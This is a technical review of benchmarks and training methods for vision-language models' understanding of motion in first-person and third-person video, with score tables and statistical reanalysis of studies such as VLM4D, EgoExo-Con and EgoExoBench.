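Suppose a woman slides a cup to her left while keeping her head still. The cup moves left in the picture from her head camera and from a camera behind her, but right in the picture from a camera facing her across the table. The wearer's left is normally the picture's left in first-person footage, but third-person footage can reverse the actor's left and right.

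A model that always answers from the camera's view will therefore make more mistakes on third-person clips, at least when the question asks about the actor's own left. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses "egocentric" to mean the camera's view rather than a worn camera, tested 103 models on what a string of characters looks like to a monkey in the scene. The models averaged 9% on four-option questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 76% of all answers gave the string as it appears from the camera. This task doesn't test motion, but the same habit would produce a wrong answer to VLM4D's question about a camel turning left "from its perspective". It would not cause mistakes on a question about the camera wearer's left.

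### Where the clips come from

Ego4D, the main source of VLM4D's first-person clips, holds 3,670 hours of daily life filmed by 931 people in nine countries. Zamani and Ziaeetabar note that the camera wearers are concentrated in cities and college towns. Much of the footage was filmed during the pandemic, so it also over-represents people staying at home.

Most of the third-person clips come from DAVIS and YouTube-VOS. Researchers built both collections to test video object segmentation, in which software traces the outline of a chosen object from frame to frame. Both therefore favour clips in which a prominent subject, such as an animal, a vehicle or an athlete, stays in view long enough to be worth tracing. Ego4D's footage, by contrast, comes from people who wore cameras while going about their day.

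In the examples that Zhou and colleagues print, the first-person question is about a ladle rotating clockwise and the third-person question is about the camel. A model that does better on the camel question might be better at third-person video, at large animals or at whole-body turns.

### The scores by viewpoint

The table gives a selection of the real-clip scores, in percent correct. A positive difference means that the model did better on first-person clips.

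| | First-person | Third-person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.6 | 99.7 | −0.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 53.2 | 42.5 | +10.7 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 57.2 | 50.5 | +6.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 32.3 | 25.8 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 48.1 | 43.0 | +5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 62.9 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.6 | 52.1 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.3 | 43.7 | −1.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 39.0 | 44.0 | −5.0 |
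| GPT-4o | 55.5 | 62.2 | −6.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.6 | 56.2 | −7.6 |
| Random choice | 24.4 | 23.2 | +1.2 |

How much of this is luck depends on the number of questions in each group. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues gives a total of 1,371 questions on real clips but doesn't divide it by viewpoint. The division can be worked out from the averages. GPT-4o scored 60.0% on all the real clips together, so if w is the share of first-person questions,

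55.5w + 62.2(1 − w) = 60.0

which gives w = 0.33. VideoLLaMA3-2B's scores give the same share. About 450 of the questions are therefore first-person and about 920 third-person.

For two separate groups of questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the scores p₁ and p₂ is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.7 points higher on first-person clips than on third-person clips. With scores near 50% on sets of 450 and 920 questions, the 95% margin of error on that difference is 5.6 points, so its true score on first-person clips could be anywhere from about four points lower to about seven points higher than on third-person clips.

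The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the 1,371 questions share 600 clips and a model that misreads a clip may miss every question about it. If that pushes the margin above six points, GPT-4o's 6.7-point gap is borderline.

Five of the 23 gaps are clearly larger than 5.6 points, three in favour of first-person clips and two in favour of third-person ones. Two more, for Microsoft's small Phi models, are about 5.6 points and go in opposite directions. Chance alone would produce about one gap in 23 larger than 5.6 points, so some of the five are probably real. Only VideoLLaMA3-2B's gap is large enough to stand out after allowing for the number of models tested.

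Zhou and colleagues write that performance varies significantly between the two perspectives. This holds for a few models, but the differences don't consistently favor either perspective. Averaged over all 23 models, the first-person score is half a point higher. A large general penalty for first-person footage would have shown up in that average, but a penalty or advantage of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. A test with the same proportions would need about 4,800 questions to detect a three-point gap in a single model.

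The differences between models are more informative than the average. GPT-4o and VideoLLaMA3-2B answered the same questions, so any chance difference between the first-person and third-person questions affected both. One did 6.7 points worse on first-person clips and the other did 10.7 points better, a gap of more than 17 points. If the first-person questions were simply harder, both models should have done worse on them, so something about these clips suits some models and not others.

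### Why the gaps don't measure viewpoint

The gap between viewpoints may come from a difference in the mix of questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of translation questions and 40% of rotation questions right from either viewpoint. If rotation made up 40% of the first-person questions and 10% of the third-person ones, the model would score 52% on the first group and 58% on the second. That six-point gap is nearly as large as GPT-4o's, even though viewpoint has no effect on the model's accuracy on either type of question. These numbers are invented, but first-person kitchen footage could well involve more rotation, since ladles, lids and taps all turn. Zhou and colleagues publish scores by viewpoint and by type of question but not for the two combined, so readers can't correct for the mix.

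Third-person footage may also allow more shortcuts. A model can often guess which way a car or a camel is moving from the way it faces, but it is harder to guess the direction of a hand holding a knife. The published results include no single-frame or no-video runs that could test this.

People get more than 99% right on both groups, which is too close to a perfect score to show whether the groups are equally difficult.

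Training is another likely cause. *PhysBrain* (2025), which uses first-person video to train models for robots, reviews earlier reports that models strong on third-person material often do worse on first-person material. It attributes this partly to cues missing from third-person training, such as hands at work and the camera wearer's own movement. First-person data is also much scarcer. Zamani and Ziaeetabar compare the largest first-person collection, Ego4D, which has 3,670 hours of video, with billions of captioned third-person images.

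A model trained mostly on third-person material might do badly on head-camera footage that it could handle well after more training. Its low score would then reflect its training data, and the first-person viewpoint need not be any harder.

Training exposure can also make first-person footage easier. Ego4D is the standard source for training models on first-person video, and EgoClip, a training set built from it, has about 3.8 million clips paired with text. Some of the models in VLM4D may have trained on the same recordings that the test uses, and DAVIS and YouTube-VOS are public too. The ten open models built for video averaged 2.4 points higher on first-person clips than on third-person clips, while the nine open image models averaged 0.8 points lower. That would fit with video models having seen more first-person footage, but the two groups also received different numbers of frames, and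 the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

Isolating viewpoint would require the same event, the same question and two cameras, which is how the tests in the next section work.

### First-person video in late 2026

VLM4D's scores by viewpoint date from mid-2025. For current models, the best evidence on first-person video is *EGOPASS-BENCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test published in November. It shows which parts of following motion from a worn camera the strongest models still fail at, but it has no third-person counterpart, so it can't show whether first-person footage is harder.

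The clips come from people wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses as they walk through streets, car-lined residential areas and parks. There are 284 clips and 2,201 questions, and each question covers a few seconds at most. Four of the five tasks are multiple choice:

- whether the wearer is moving from place to place;
- whether the wearer turned their head or changed course, in which direction and in what order;
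- whether a named object is stationary, is moving, or started or stopped;
- whether a named object affects the wearer's path, and whether it needs more or less attention at one moment than at another.

An object counts as affecting the path if, within two seconds, it could collide with the wearer, block the way, or require the wearer to start adjusting. The table gives selected scores, in percent correct. Most models received two frames per second, and Gemma received the video file itself.

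| | All four tasks | Wearer moving | Turning | Object's motion | Effect on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 89.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 | 86.1 | 43.8 | 91.3 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 87.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 86.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 81.2 | 37.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 32.6 |
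| GPT-5.6 Sol, no video | 45.5 | 49.8 | 8.5 | 78.4 | 37.5 |

The human score is the average of two people who had no part in the filming. They first practised on 17 other clips and discussed the criteria, which may have given them some advantage over the models, which had only written definitions. The 20-point gap between them and GPT-6 Astra is still far larger than the margin of error from the choice of clips, which is about three points for Astra's score.

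### Moving objects are easy to guess

GPT-6 Astra's 91.3% on the motion of objects looks close to solved, but the bottom row of the table changes its meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.4% of these questions right without seeing anything. The question names the object, and a hedge or a bollard doesn't move, while a cyclist usually does. People scored only 16 points above that blind result. Astra covered 13 of those 16 points and Sol, once it had the frames, covered eight. (Astra's own score without video might differ from Sol's.)

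The task also doesn't test whether a model can tell which way an object moves. A model can identify a moving cyclist correctly and still confuse left with right, so these scores can't be compared with the direction scores in VLM4D.

### Did the wearer turn, or only look?

Models fall furthest behind people on turning questions. Seeing the frames raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 8.46% to 33.85%, its largest gain on any task, but part of that gain comes from the low starting score. Without the frames, Sol scored far below what random choice among a handful of options would normally give, so it must have favoured answers that were usually wrong. It may have often chosen "uncertain", which is never the correct answer to a turning question. If so, the frames would have raised the score simply by making Sol choose a definite answer more often.

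Even with the frames, no model came close to the human score of 83.3% on turning. Gemma 4 31B did best at 55.0%, but it was well behind on whether the wearer was moving at all. GPT-6 Astra almost matched people on the wearer's movement but scored 43.8% on turning.

First-person footage doesn't show the person who is moving, so a model has to infer their movement from changes in the scene. When the person moves forward, the whole scene expands and moves past the camera, and Astra evidently detects this. To tell a head turn from a change of course, a model must also distinguish the camera's rotation from its movement through space and check whether the new direction lasts. Models often confused these two kinds of camera motion in DSI-Bench. At two frames per second, a typical 2.5-second window gives a model about five or six frames to make both judgments. The two people agreed with each other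 on 83% of the turning questions, so some of these questions are hard to judge.

More footage may help some models. When Wang and colleagues added the preceding clip for a smaller set of questions, Astra's correct answers on turning rose from 34 to 38 out of 45, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26 to 22. The extra footage could also change which answers were correct.

### Is it in the way?

The models also did poorly on questions about how objects relate to the wearer's path. Always answering that the object is irrelevant would score 39.7%, and several models failed to beat that. GPT-6 Astra beat it by about 10 points, and people beat it by 40.

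Wang and colleagues argue that a model can recognise motion without understanding what it means for the camera wearer. For 394 objects that appeared in both tasks, Astra got 91% of the motion questions right and 66% of the path questions. But much of that gap comes from the questions themselves, since Sol's scores on the two tasks were 41 points apart without any video and 40 points apart with it. On the 394 shared objects, the frames helped more with the path questions, adding 80 correct answers compared with 32 for motion.

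A closer comparison supports their argument better. In 313 cases, Astra correctly judged both whether the wearer was moving and whether the object was. It still misjudged the object's effect on the path in 96 of them, and both people got 74 of those 96 right. Even so, Astra may have failed to see rather than to reason. It could correctly judge that two walkers are moving without seeing their direction or speed, and so miss whether they are on a collision course or will pass metres apart.

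One common mistake is to assume that a person who is getting closer is also getting in the way. In one clip, a pedestrian approaches the wearer but steps aside, clearing the path. Six of the eight models that received frames answered that the pedestrian needed more attention than before.

Astra likewise answered "more" to 112 of the 181 questions where the right answer was "less". That figure may exaggerate the mistake, because the team balanced the answers by asking some comparisons backwards, naming the later moment first. Judging by the published counts, 142 of the 181 questions were reversed in this way. A model could correctly detect that a bollard was getting closer, overlook the reversed order and answer "more". Sol's results are consistent with this explanation, since the frames lowered its score on the reversed questions from 114 correct answers to 84.

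### Finding obstacles without a hint

In the fifth task, the model has to list everything that affects the wearer's path, without being given the objects' names, and say how the attention each one needs has changed. It loses credit for listing things that don't matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.7% for finding the right objects, compared with 79.5% for people. Returning an empty list every time would score 36.8%, because in many clips nothing affects the path.

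Astra scored 60% on crossing traffic, where someone's path crossed the wearer's, but only 30% on fixed obstacles, such as a hedge or post that narrowed the way. Every other model also scored higher on crossing traffic. A hedge becomes an obstacle only because the wearer is walking towards it, so the model has to account for the camera's own movement. Fixed objects may also be less noticeable than a cyclist.

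The models rarely answer that the evidence is insufficient when that is the correct choice. It is correct for 72 of the multiple-choice questions, as can happen when something blocks the view or an object leaves the frame. Nine of the 14 model set-ups that Wang and colleagues tested got none of these questions right, and the best got eight.

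## Do models agree with themselves when one event is filmed from both viewpoints?

Models often disagree with themselves across the two viewpoints, which people rarely do. The scores in *EgoExo-Con* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) imply that people gave the same yes-or-no answer for both views of an event about 95% of the time, compared with about 83% for GPT-5 and about 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

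Paired footage tests whether a model can answer correctly from either view alone, answer consistently across the two, and combine them when it receives both. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent even when it is wrong, and a model that does well on each view alone may gain nothing from having both.

### What a shared event settles

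When two cameras record one event, the people, objects and actions are the same in both clips, unlike in VLM4D's two groups. A question such as whether someone stirs the pot between 10 and 20 seconds also has the same right answer for both clips. A consistent gap in score between the two viewpoints must then come from what each camera recorded, or from how much a model has trained on that kind of footage.

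The two recordings still don't show the same things. The head camera may miss the wearer's body, while a camera across the room may show the hands as only a few pixels, partly hidden by someone's back. Jung and colleagues found the annotation "a person is smiling" on a clip from the smiling person's own camera, which doesn't show their face. They rewrote their questions to mention only things visible in both views, and four people checked the new versions. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes cases where one camera shows much less than the other.

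Detailed work with the hands can be easier to recognise in first-person video. For *ENIGMA-360*, Ragusa, Leonardi and colleagues (2026) filmed 180 repair sessions in an industrial laboratory with a head-mounted and a fixed camera. They trained four programs to recognise the repair steps, separately for each view, and all four did better on first-person video. TimeSformer, for example, got 68% of frames right from the head camera and 58% from the fixed one. The researchers attribute the gap to hands and parts that look small or are hidden in the fixed camera's view.

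### What two scores of 60% can hide

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about paired clips, once from each view, and gets 60 right from each. Its joint accuracy, the share of questions it gets right from both views, can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

| | Right in both | Right in first-person only | Right in third-person only | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong on the same question twice | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
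| Results in the two views unrelated | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Knows the same 20 answers in both views, tosses a coin otherwise | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always wrong on the same questions | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If a model's accuracies in the two views are p and q, its joint accuracy (the share of questions it answers correctly in both) lies between p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the smaller of p and q. If both accuracies are 60%, a joint accuracy of 36% (0.6 × 0.6) would mean that success in one view is unrelated to success in the other. That would be a poor result, because some questions are easier than others from any angle, and this alone should push joint accuracy above 36%.

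The third row matters most for interpreting real scores. The model in that row recognises exactly the same events from both viewpoints, but it guesses so often that its joint accuracy is 20 points below its accuracy in each view. A low joint score is therefore weak evidence of a problem with viewpoint when the single-view scores are also low.

### Right in one view, right in both

EgoExo-Con has 1,148 paired clips and 2,269 descriptions of events in them. The clips come from CharadesEgo and LEMMA, which show daily activities at home, and from Ego-Exo4D, which shows skilled activities such as bike repair and climbing. The clips last 86 seconds on average, and the described events last about 13 seconds.

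In the verification task, a model answers yes or no to whether a described event happens during a given stretch of the clip. Half the descriptions are subtly false, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. The table shows selected results in percent. The two columns after "Both right" use the calculations from the previous table. The last column adds the questions a model got wrong in both views, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same.

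| | Third-person | First-person | Both right | If unrelated | If same knowledge plus coin tosses | Same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 | 70.1 | 52.3 | 49.4 | 55.4 | 64.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.4 | 64.7 | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.8 | 72.3 |
| TimeChat-VT | 62.1 | 61.4 | 42.1 | 38.1 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 83.2 |
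| Video-LLaMA3 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 36.6 | 31.0 | 33.5 | 61.9 |
| Always "yes" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 100 |

No model in the table does much better from one viewpoint than from the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 have almost the same joint accuracy. Gemini is right more often than GPT-5 but contradicts itself on over a third of the questions. GPT-5 rarely changes its answer, but it is wrong from both views on 31% of the questions. Some of its consistency could come from answering "no" when in doubt, and the published scores aren't enough to rule this out.

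Jung and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues specific to each view, because joint accuracy in the open models is often little more than half the single-view accuracy. The verification scores don't establish this. Four of the eight open models in the main comparison score below 50% from each view, so there is little sign that they can do the task, and random guessing would give a joint accuracy of 25%. TimeChat-VT's joint accuracy of 42.1% is almost exactly what it would score if it recognised the same events from both views and guessed on the rest. A user would still get conflicting answers about one event, but the cause may be guessing rather than reliance on view-specific cues.

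The second task is better evidence because guessing rarely works. The model has to give an event's start and end times, and its answer counts as correct if the overlap with the actual interval is at least half of the total time the two cover. If the event runs from 10 to 20 seconds, an answer of 12 to 22 is correct because it overlaps for 8 of the 12 seconds covered, while 14 to 24 is wrong because it overlaps for only 6 of 14.

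Gemini 2.5 Flash found 42.0% of the events from the third-person view and 45.9% from the first-person view, but only 20.8% from both. If the two results were independent, the overlap would be 19.3%, so Gemini was only slightly more likely to find an event from one view when it had found it from the other. GPT-5 found about a third from each view and 20.1% from both, well above the 11.3% expected if its results were independent. People found 67.3% from both, close to their 72.4% and 73.0% for the separate views. Some of the models' disagreements will be near misses, since shifting an answer by two seconds can change whether it counts as correct.

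The average gap between viewpoints is small because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Most models did better from the third-person view in CharadesEgo and from the first-person view in LEMMA. Video-LLaMA3 located 57.1% of CharadesEgo's events in third-person video and 51.1% in first-person video. In LEMMA, it located 11.7% in third-person video and 22.9% in first-person video. Jung and colleagues suggest that a head camera helps when the wearer stays in one place and works with their hands, but hurts when the wearer moves around and the view keeps changing.

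### Training a model to agree with itself

Training on both views of the same events worked no better than training on one. The open model TimeSuite located 54.0% of CharadesEgo's events from both views after fine-tuning on first-person clips from CharadesEgo and Ego-Exo4D, 59.5% after fine-tuning on third-person clips, and 51.3% after fine-tuning on both, with twice the data. The three kinds of training gave similar results in the other models that Jung and colleagues tuned.

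Their own method, View-GRPO, rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to the same question and learns from how each compares with the rest. If response i earns reward rᵢ, training makes it more or less likely according to

(rᵢ − average reward) / spread of the rewards

so a response gains only by beating the model's other attempts. View-GRPO adds up one reward for the required format, one for accuracy, and one for the reasoning:

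reasoning reward = 0.7 · S + 0.3 · C

For S, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how closely the reasoning matches an explanation that GPT-5 wrote for the same clip and view. C measures how much the actions and objects mentioned in the reasoning overlap between the two views. If the reasoning for one view mentions a knife, a carrot and a hand, and the reasoning for the other mentions a knife, a carrot and a table, they share two of four objects, so the object overlap is 0.5.

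The table shows verification scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent, with the share of events located from both views in the last column.

| | Third-person | First-person | Both right | Located from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.3 | 56.3 | 33.0 | 6.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6 | 58.0 | 41.4 | 14.9 |
| GRPO without the reasoning reward | 55.2 | 57.6 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| GRPO with S only | 58.3 | 58.1 | 44.7 | 18.3 |
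| View-GRPO | 58.6 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 18.7 |

Joint accuracy rose by 12 points, while accuracy from each view rose by two to four. Some of the added consistency came from getting the same questions wrong from both views, the share of which rose from 22% to 28%. The term that directly rewards agreement, C, added 0.4 points to each joint score. Nearly all the benefit of the reasoning reward came from imitating GPT-5's explanations, so View-GRPO works mostly by passing on a stronger model's reasoning.

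The 12-point gain is also doubtful because the untrained model's overall score of 33.0% is inconsistent with its results on the three separate collections. Jung and colleagues report joint accuracy on verification of at least 41.9% for each collection, so 33.0% can't be an average of those results. If the separate results are right, View-GRPO hardly improved verification in this model. The scores for locating events don't have this inconsistency. InternVL3.5-8B also improved, from 50.7% to 62.4% on verification and from 3.0% to 10.6% on locating events from both views.

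### Matching one view to the other

*EgoExoBench* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows a model both views together, which EgoExo-Con never does. It has 7,330 four-option questions in eleven subtasks. The model has to match content across views in four subtasks, match viewpoints or movements in three, and relate events in time in four. The table gives scores in percent, with chance at 25%.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
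|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 95.5 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| Same action | 90.0 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| Same object in use | 92.2 | 67.3 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Same person | 94.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| Which person wears the camera | 100 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| Direction of movement | 96.7 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 37.0 |
| Which body part does what | 85.5 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 48.1 |
| Next action | 91.1 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
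| Order of two actions | 87.8 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 33.6 |
| Differences between two sequences of steps | 88.9 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 46.1 |
| Level of skill | 68.9 | 33.4 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| Average | 90.1 | 51.7 | 48.0 | 44.7 |

The human scores come from 330 of the questions, and people had three minutes for each. With only one minute, they averaged 64.6%, so much of their lead depends on having time to compare several clips.

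Models did best when a still picture was enough to match the two views, as in finding the camera wearer or the object in use, and much worse on direction and order. They can at least tell several clips apart. When He and colleagues showed models five clips, two of them identical, every model picked out the identical pair at least 77% of the time.

Motion is not the main reason for the low scores on order. The model sees one action in a first-person clip and a neighbouring action in a third-person clip, then picks one of four options: the first-person action comes before the other, comes after it, is part of it, or contains it. He and colleagues kept only pairs in which one action has to precede the other, so someone who recognised both actions could usually work out the order from common sense. A model that ruled out only the two options in which one action is part of the other would score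 50% by guessing, but none reached 36%.

Asking models to think step by step lowered the scores of four models on most subtasks, based on samples of 100 questions per subtask. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost about 20 points on matching people and matching actions. In one example, GPT-4o correctly reasoned that the camera wearer was standing next to someone in a blue jacket, then chose the person in the blue jacket as the wearer. The two highest-scoring models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are trained to reason before they answer, so this result applies to prompting older models and is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

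Ragusa and colleagues' laboratory footage shows more clearly how far matching depends on appearance. Qwen3-VL-8B was given a first-person clip and had to choose the third-person clip of the same moment from four options. Its accuracy was 53.7% when the wrong options showed other people doing other things, 41.6% when they showed other people doing the same thing, and 28.6% when they showed the same person doing the same thing at another time. In this hardest version, only the exact course of the movement or small changes on the workbench could identify the right clip. When the model was given a third-person clip and had to choose the first-person one, it scored 24.5% on the hardest version. Ragusa and colleagues give no human score and note that some of the clips look nearly identical, so people may also be unable to solve part of the hardest version.

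### Does a second camera help?

Giving a model both videos helps a little on average. *EgoExoMem* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 2,600 four-option questions about paired videos of cooking, bike repair and other household tasks, mostly a few minutes long. Models received the first-person video, the third-person video or both. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in percent.

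| | First-person | Third-person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where an object is usually kept | 58.1 | 51.4 | 62.9 |
| Where a person was at a given moment | 62.5 | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Where an object ended up | 63.5 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| Where something lies relative to the wearer | 38.9 | 34.6 | 38.7 |
| State of an object, such as sliced or whole | 56.4 | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| Where one object lies relative to another | 54.4 | 44.6 | 56.3 |
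| Where a second person is | 48.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Order of actions | 34.7 | 38.9 | 44.9 |
| Average | 52.2 | 49.5 | 55.3 |

The head camera is better for the state of objects and for directions from the wearer, and the room camera is better for locating people, except for the second person. Liu and colleagues found that the rooms are small and the people work together, so the second person often also appears in the wearer's view.

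On half of the question types, using both views together gave slightly lower scores than using the better view alone. A model that could tell which view to rely on would score at least as well with both views as with the better one alone.

The average gain of three points also overstates what the second viewpoint adds. To keep the number of frames equal, Liu and colleagues gave models the same video twice in the single-view test, so the models saw 16 different frames there and 32 with both views. When the team used software to pick relevant and varied frames, Gemini scored 56.6% from the first-person video alone, more than it had scored with evenly spaced frames from both videos. E²-Select, their method for choosing frames from both videos, raised the score to 58.2%. Choosing frames well therefore helped more than adding the second camera, which gained 1.6 points. For InternVL3.5, Liu and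 colleagues report an average of 56.3% with E²-Select, but the eight individual scores average 54.3%, half a point above the same model's score with selected first-person frames.

How the frames are arranged may matter as much as the number of cameras. *CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on when things happened in Ego-Exo4D recordings. The model scored 45.2% with each camera's frames in a separate series and 53.6% with the frames from each moment tiled into one image. With tiling, the model doesn't have to work out which frames belong together. Tiling didn't help it put events in order, however, and that score fell slightly, from 49.2% to 48.0%. Models are also poor at choosing which camera to use. GPT-5.2 picked the most informative one for a given action 34.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

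A second video can also help for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. In EgoExoBench, adding a third-person demonstration raised InternVL3-78B's score on predicting the camera wearer's next action from 41.9% to 51.0%. The demonstration runs longer than the first-person clip, so it may show the next step.

### The newest models

GPT-6 is the largest advance on paired footage so far. *EgoExo-Next* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a task that requires following an action and changing viewpoint at once. The model is given four first-person frames and chooses which of four third-person pictures shows what comes next. All four pictures come from the same action, and the wrong ones may be too early or too late. Three other tasks test the two skills separately. The table gives the average of the indoor and outdoor scores in percent, with chance at 25%.

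| | Next picture, first-person | Same moment, other view | Next picture, third-person | Next picture, first-person to third-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-6 | – | – | – | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.0 | 37.9 | 47.8 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 50.9 | 43.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54.7 | 38.4 | 43.1 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 only on the combined task because of its cost. It scored 60.2%, nearly twice GPT-5.2's score but 37 points below people. The API models could use at most 32 tokens per reply, which left little room to write out reasoning. The first and third columns are not a fair comparison of viewpoints, because many of the first-person clips come from collections with no third-person counterpart.

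To find out why the combined task is hard, Li and colleagues gave five older models extra pictures on 200 of the questions. The models averaged 29.6% without the extra pictures, 43.2% with the current moment from the third-person camera, 41.7% with the next moment from the first-person camera, and 58.6% with both. With both pictures, the models have a first-person view of the right answer and a guide to how the two cameras relate, but they still fail on about four questions in ten. Matching the views is therefore a large part of the difficulty, separate from predicting what happens next.

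The models do use the earlier frames. On the three tasks about what comes next, the same five models averaged 40.6% with all the frames in order, 35.6% with only the last frame and 31.7% with the frames shuffled. Shuffling probably lowers scores more than removing the earlier frames because it hides which frame is the latest, which makes it unclear what "next" refers to.

### Which of these questions are about motion?

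Very few of them test whether a model can tell which way something moved. EgoExo-Con covers whether and when an action happens, and EgoExoMem mostly covers places, states and the order of actions. EgoExo-Next comes closer, because a model has to judge how far a movement has got to tell the right picture from one that is slightly too late, but it can do that without naming a direction.

The exception is EgoExoBench's subtask on direction, which has 300 questions. Annotators watched paired recordings from Ego-Exo4D, chose a movement by the wearer or an object, and described its direction as seen from one of the third-person cameras. The model has to pick the third-person clip that fits the description. People got 96.7% right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 38.0%, about what it would score if it knew 17% of the answers and guessed the rest. Its mistakes could come from misreading the direction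 within a clip or from failing to translate it between cameras. EgoExoBench doesn't include the same questions within a single view, which would separate the two causes.

Giving the same answer for both videos can also be wrong when the question is about direction, because a cup that the camera wearer slides to her left can move right in the other camera's picture. A model that answers "left" for both videos is correct if the question means the wearer's left, but wrong about the second video if it means left in the picture. A paired test of direction would need to state the reference frame in every question and, for directions in the picture, expect different answers when the two pictures show different directions.

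## What kinds of training improve the understanding of motion, and do the gains carry over?

Training on questions about motion can raise a model's score on questions of the same kind by 35 to 42 points. The same models gained 2 to 18 points on VLM4D, a benchmark that another team built from different videos, and those gains were often mainly on one kind of clip.

Earlier sections covered training for single skills: DeltaDirect for direction across the picture, written paths for the shell game, and View-GRPO for agreement between two views. The methods below are meant to improve a broader understanding of movement in three dimensions, usually with a moving camera.

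### A shortage of correct labels

Ordinary training data is a poor source for learning about motion. Zhou and colleagues searched the 2,092,803 samples in four collections used to train video models for words about direction, movement, rotation and viewpoint, and found at least one in 55.6% of them. But their list included broad terms such as "behind", "around" and "going", so many of these samples may not describe motion.

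They then checked 100 of the matching descriptions by hand in ShareGPT4Video, the collection with the highest density of such words. Fewer than ten were accurate. Allowing for sampling error, the share of accurate descriptions among all the matches is probably below 17%. In a caption they print from another collection, a person is "moving left, near the kitchen table", but the direction is wrong. A model can't learn what "left" looks like if the word accompanies movement in every direction.

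### Training on part of the test

To see whether better training examples would help, the team trained two open models on 80% of VLM4D's real questions, on its synthetic questions, or on both, then tested them on the remaining real questions. Scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Training questions | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 43.4 |
| Synthetic | 42.5 | 48.6 |
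| Real | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Both | 55.5 | 56.3 |

Of the roughly 274 questions in the test portion, Qwen2-VL-7B answered about 44 more correctly after training on real clips. Adding the synthetic clips gave it about three more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of synthetic data matters, but the training also included fewer synthetic questions (at most 445, all in one format) than real ones (about 1,100, and varied).

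These gains are weak evidence that the models understand motion better in general, because the same people wrote the training and test questions. A model could have improved by learning, for example, that the answer to a counting question is usually a small number. Many questions also share a clip, and Zhou and colleagues describe a random split without saying whether they kept all questions about one clip together. If they didn't, the models had already trained on many of the test clips.

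The team also gave InternVideo2 a reconstruction of each scene, without retraining the model. Software called Feature4X rebuilt each of the 50 DAVIS clips mentioned earlier as a moving three-dimensional scene and attached InternVideo2's visual features to it. The model then answered from those features instead of the video. Its score rose by 1.4 points, to 37.4%, when it reasoned first and by 4.7 points, to 29.0%, when it answered directly. The published percentages fit a set of 214 questions, so the gains would be three and ten questions. Feature4X has to fit a new reconstruction to every clip, which takes a lot of computing.

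### Calculating the answers from geometry

Software can calculate the answers to training questions if captions are unreliable and people are slow. Cho and colleagues did this for 4DP-QA, a training set of 400,000 examples. Their videos come from driving and physics simulations and from first-person indoor recordings, all of which include the positions of the camera and objects. The questions cover 13 topics, including camera movement, rotation and whether a person or car moves forwards from its own viewpoint. The software leaves out movements that are too slight to judge.

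The set also trains models to separate an object's movement from the camera's, using a task called true-motion tracking. In ordinary tracking, the model reports where a point appears in each frame:

p(t) = Π(K, T(t), X(t))

In true-motion tracking, it reports where the point would appear if the camera had stayed where it was at time t₀:

m(t) = Π(K, T(t₀), X(t))

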